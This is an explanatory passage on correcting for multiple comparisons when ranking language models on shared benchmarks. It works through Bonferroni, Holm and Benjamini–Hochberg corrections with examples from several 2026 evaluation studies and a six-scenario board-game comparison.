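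### Many comparisons at once

Testing more pairs of methods makes a false alarm more likely, and six methods make 15 pairs, while the eleven in He and colleagues' EvoTest comparison make 55. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair differed significantly. Six independent tests would have produced at least one false alarm 26% of the time, but false alarms tend to occur together in pairs that share a model. The *Bonferroni* correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, reduced the rate to 4%.

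The *Holm* correction is less strict but still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among all reported differences.

The differences that lose significance under these corrections are mostly between neighbours in a ranking. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions and found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models and finds no significant difference for three of the eight neighbouring pairs. It corrects for all 36 because a ranking implies a claim about every pair, including pairs the paper doesn't discuss. Large differences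 usually remain significant. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks unrelated to the APEX agent, 34 of 36 differences remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and both exceptions were between neighbours.

Testing each game separately also raises the chance of a false positive. If two equally good methods play nine games, independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of showing a "significant" difference in at least one game. A single test of the suite average avoids this, provided the researchers chose the average beforehand. If they claim that a method is especially good at one game, they need to correct for all the games they could have singled out.

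Corrections can also make it impossible for a small experiment to produce a significant result. In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Max play six matched scenarios of the board game Splendor with each scaffold, with the same starting position, seat and opponents. It placed higher with Qwen Code in all six. If the scaffolds were equally good and ties impossible, the probability of either one winning all six would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 0.031. That is the smallest p-value this test can give with six scenarios. Because this was one of four such comparisons, the correction raises it to 0.125, so no result could have been significant. The team treats the finding as a reason to repeat the experiment.
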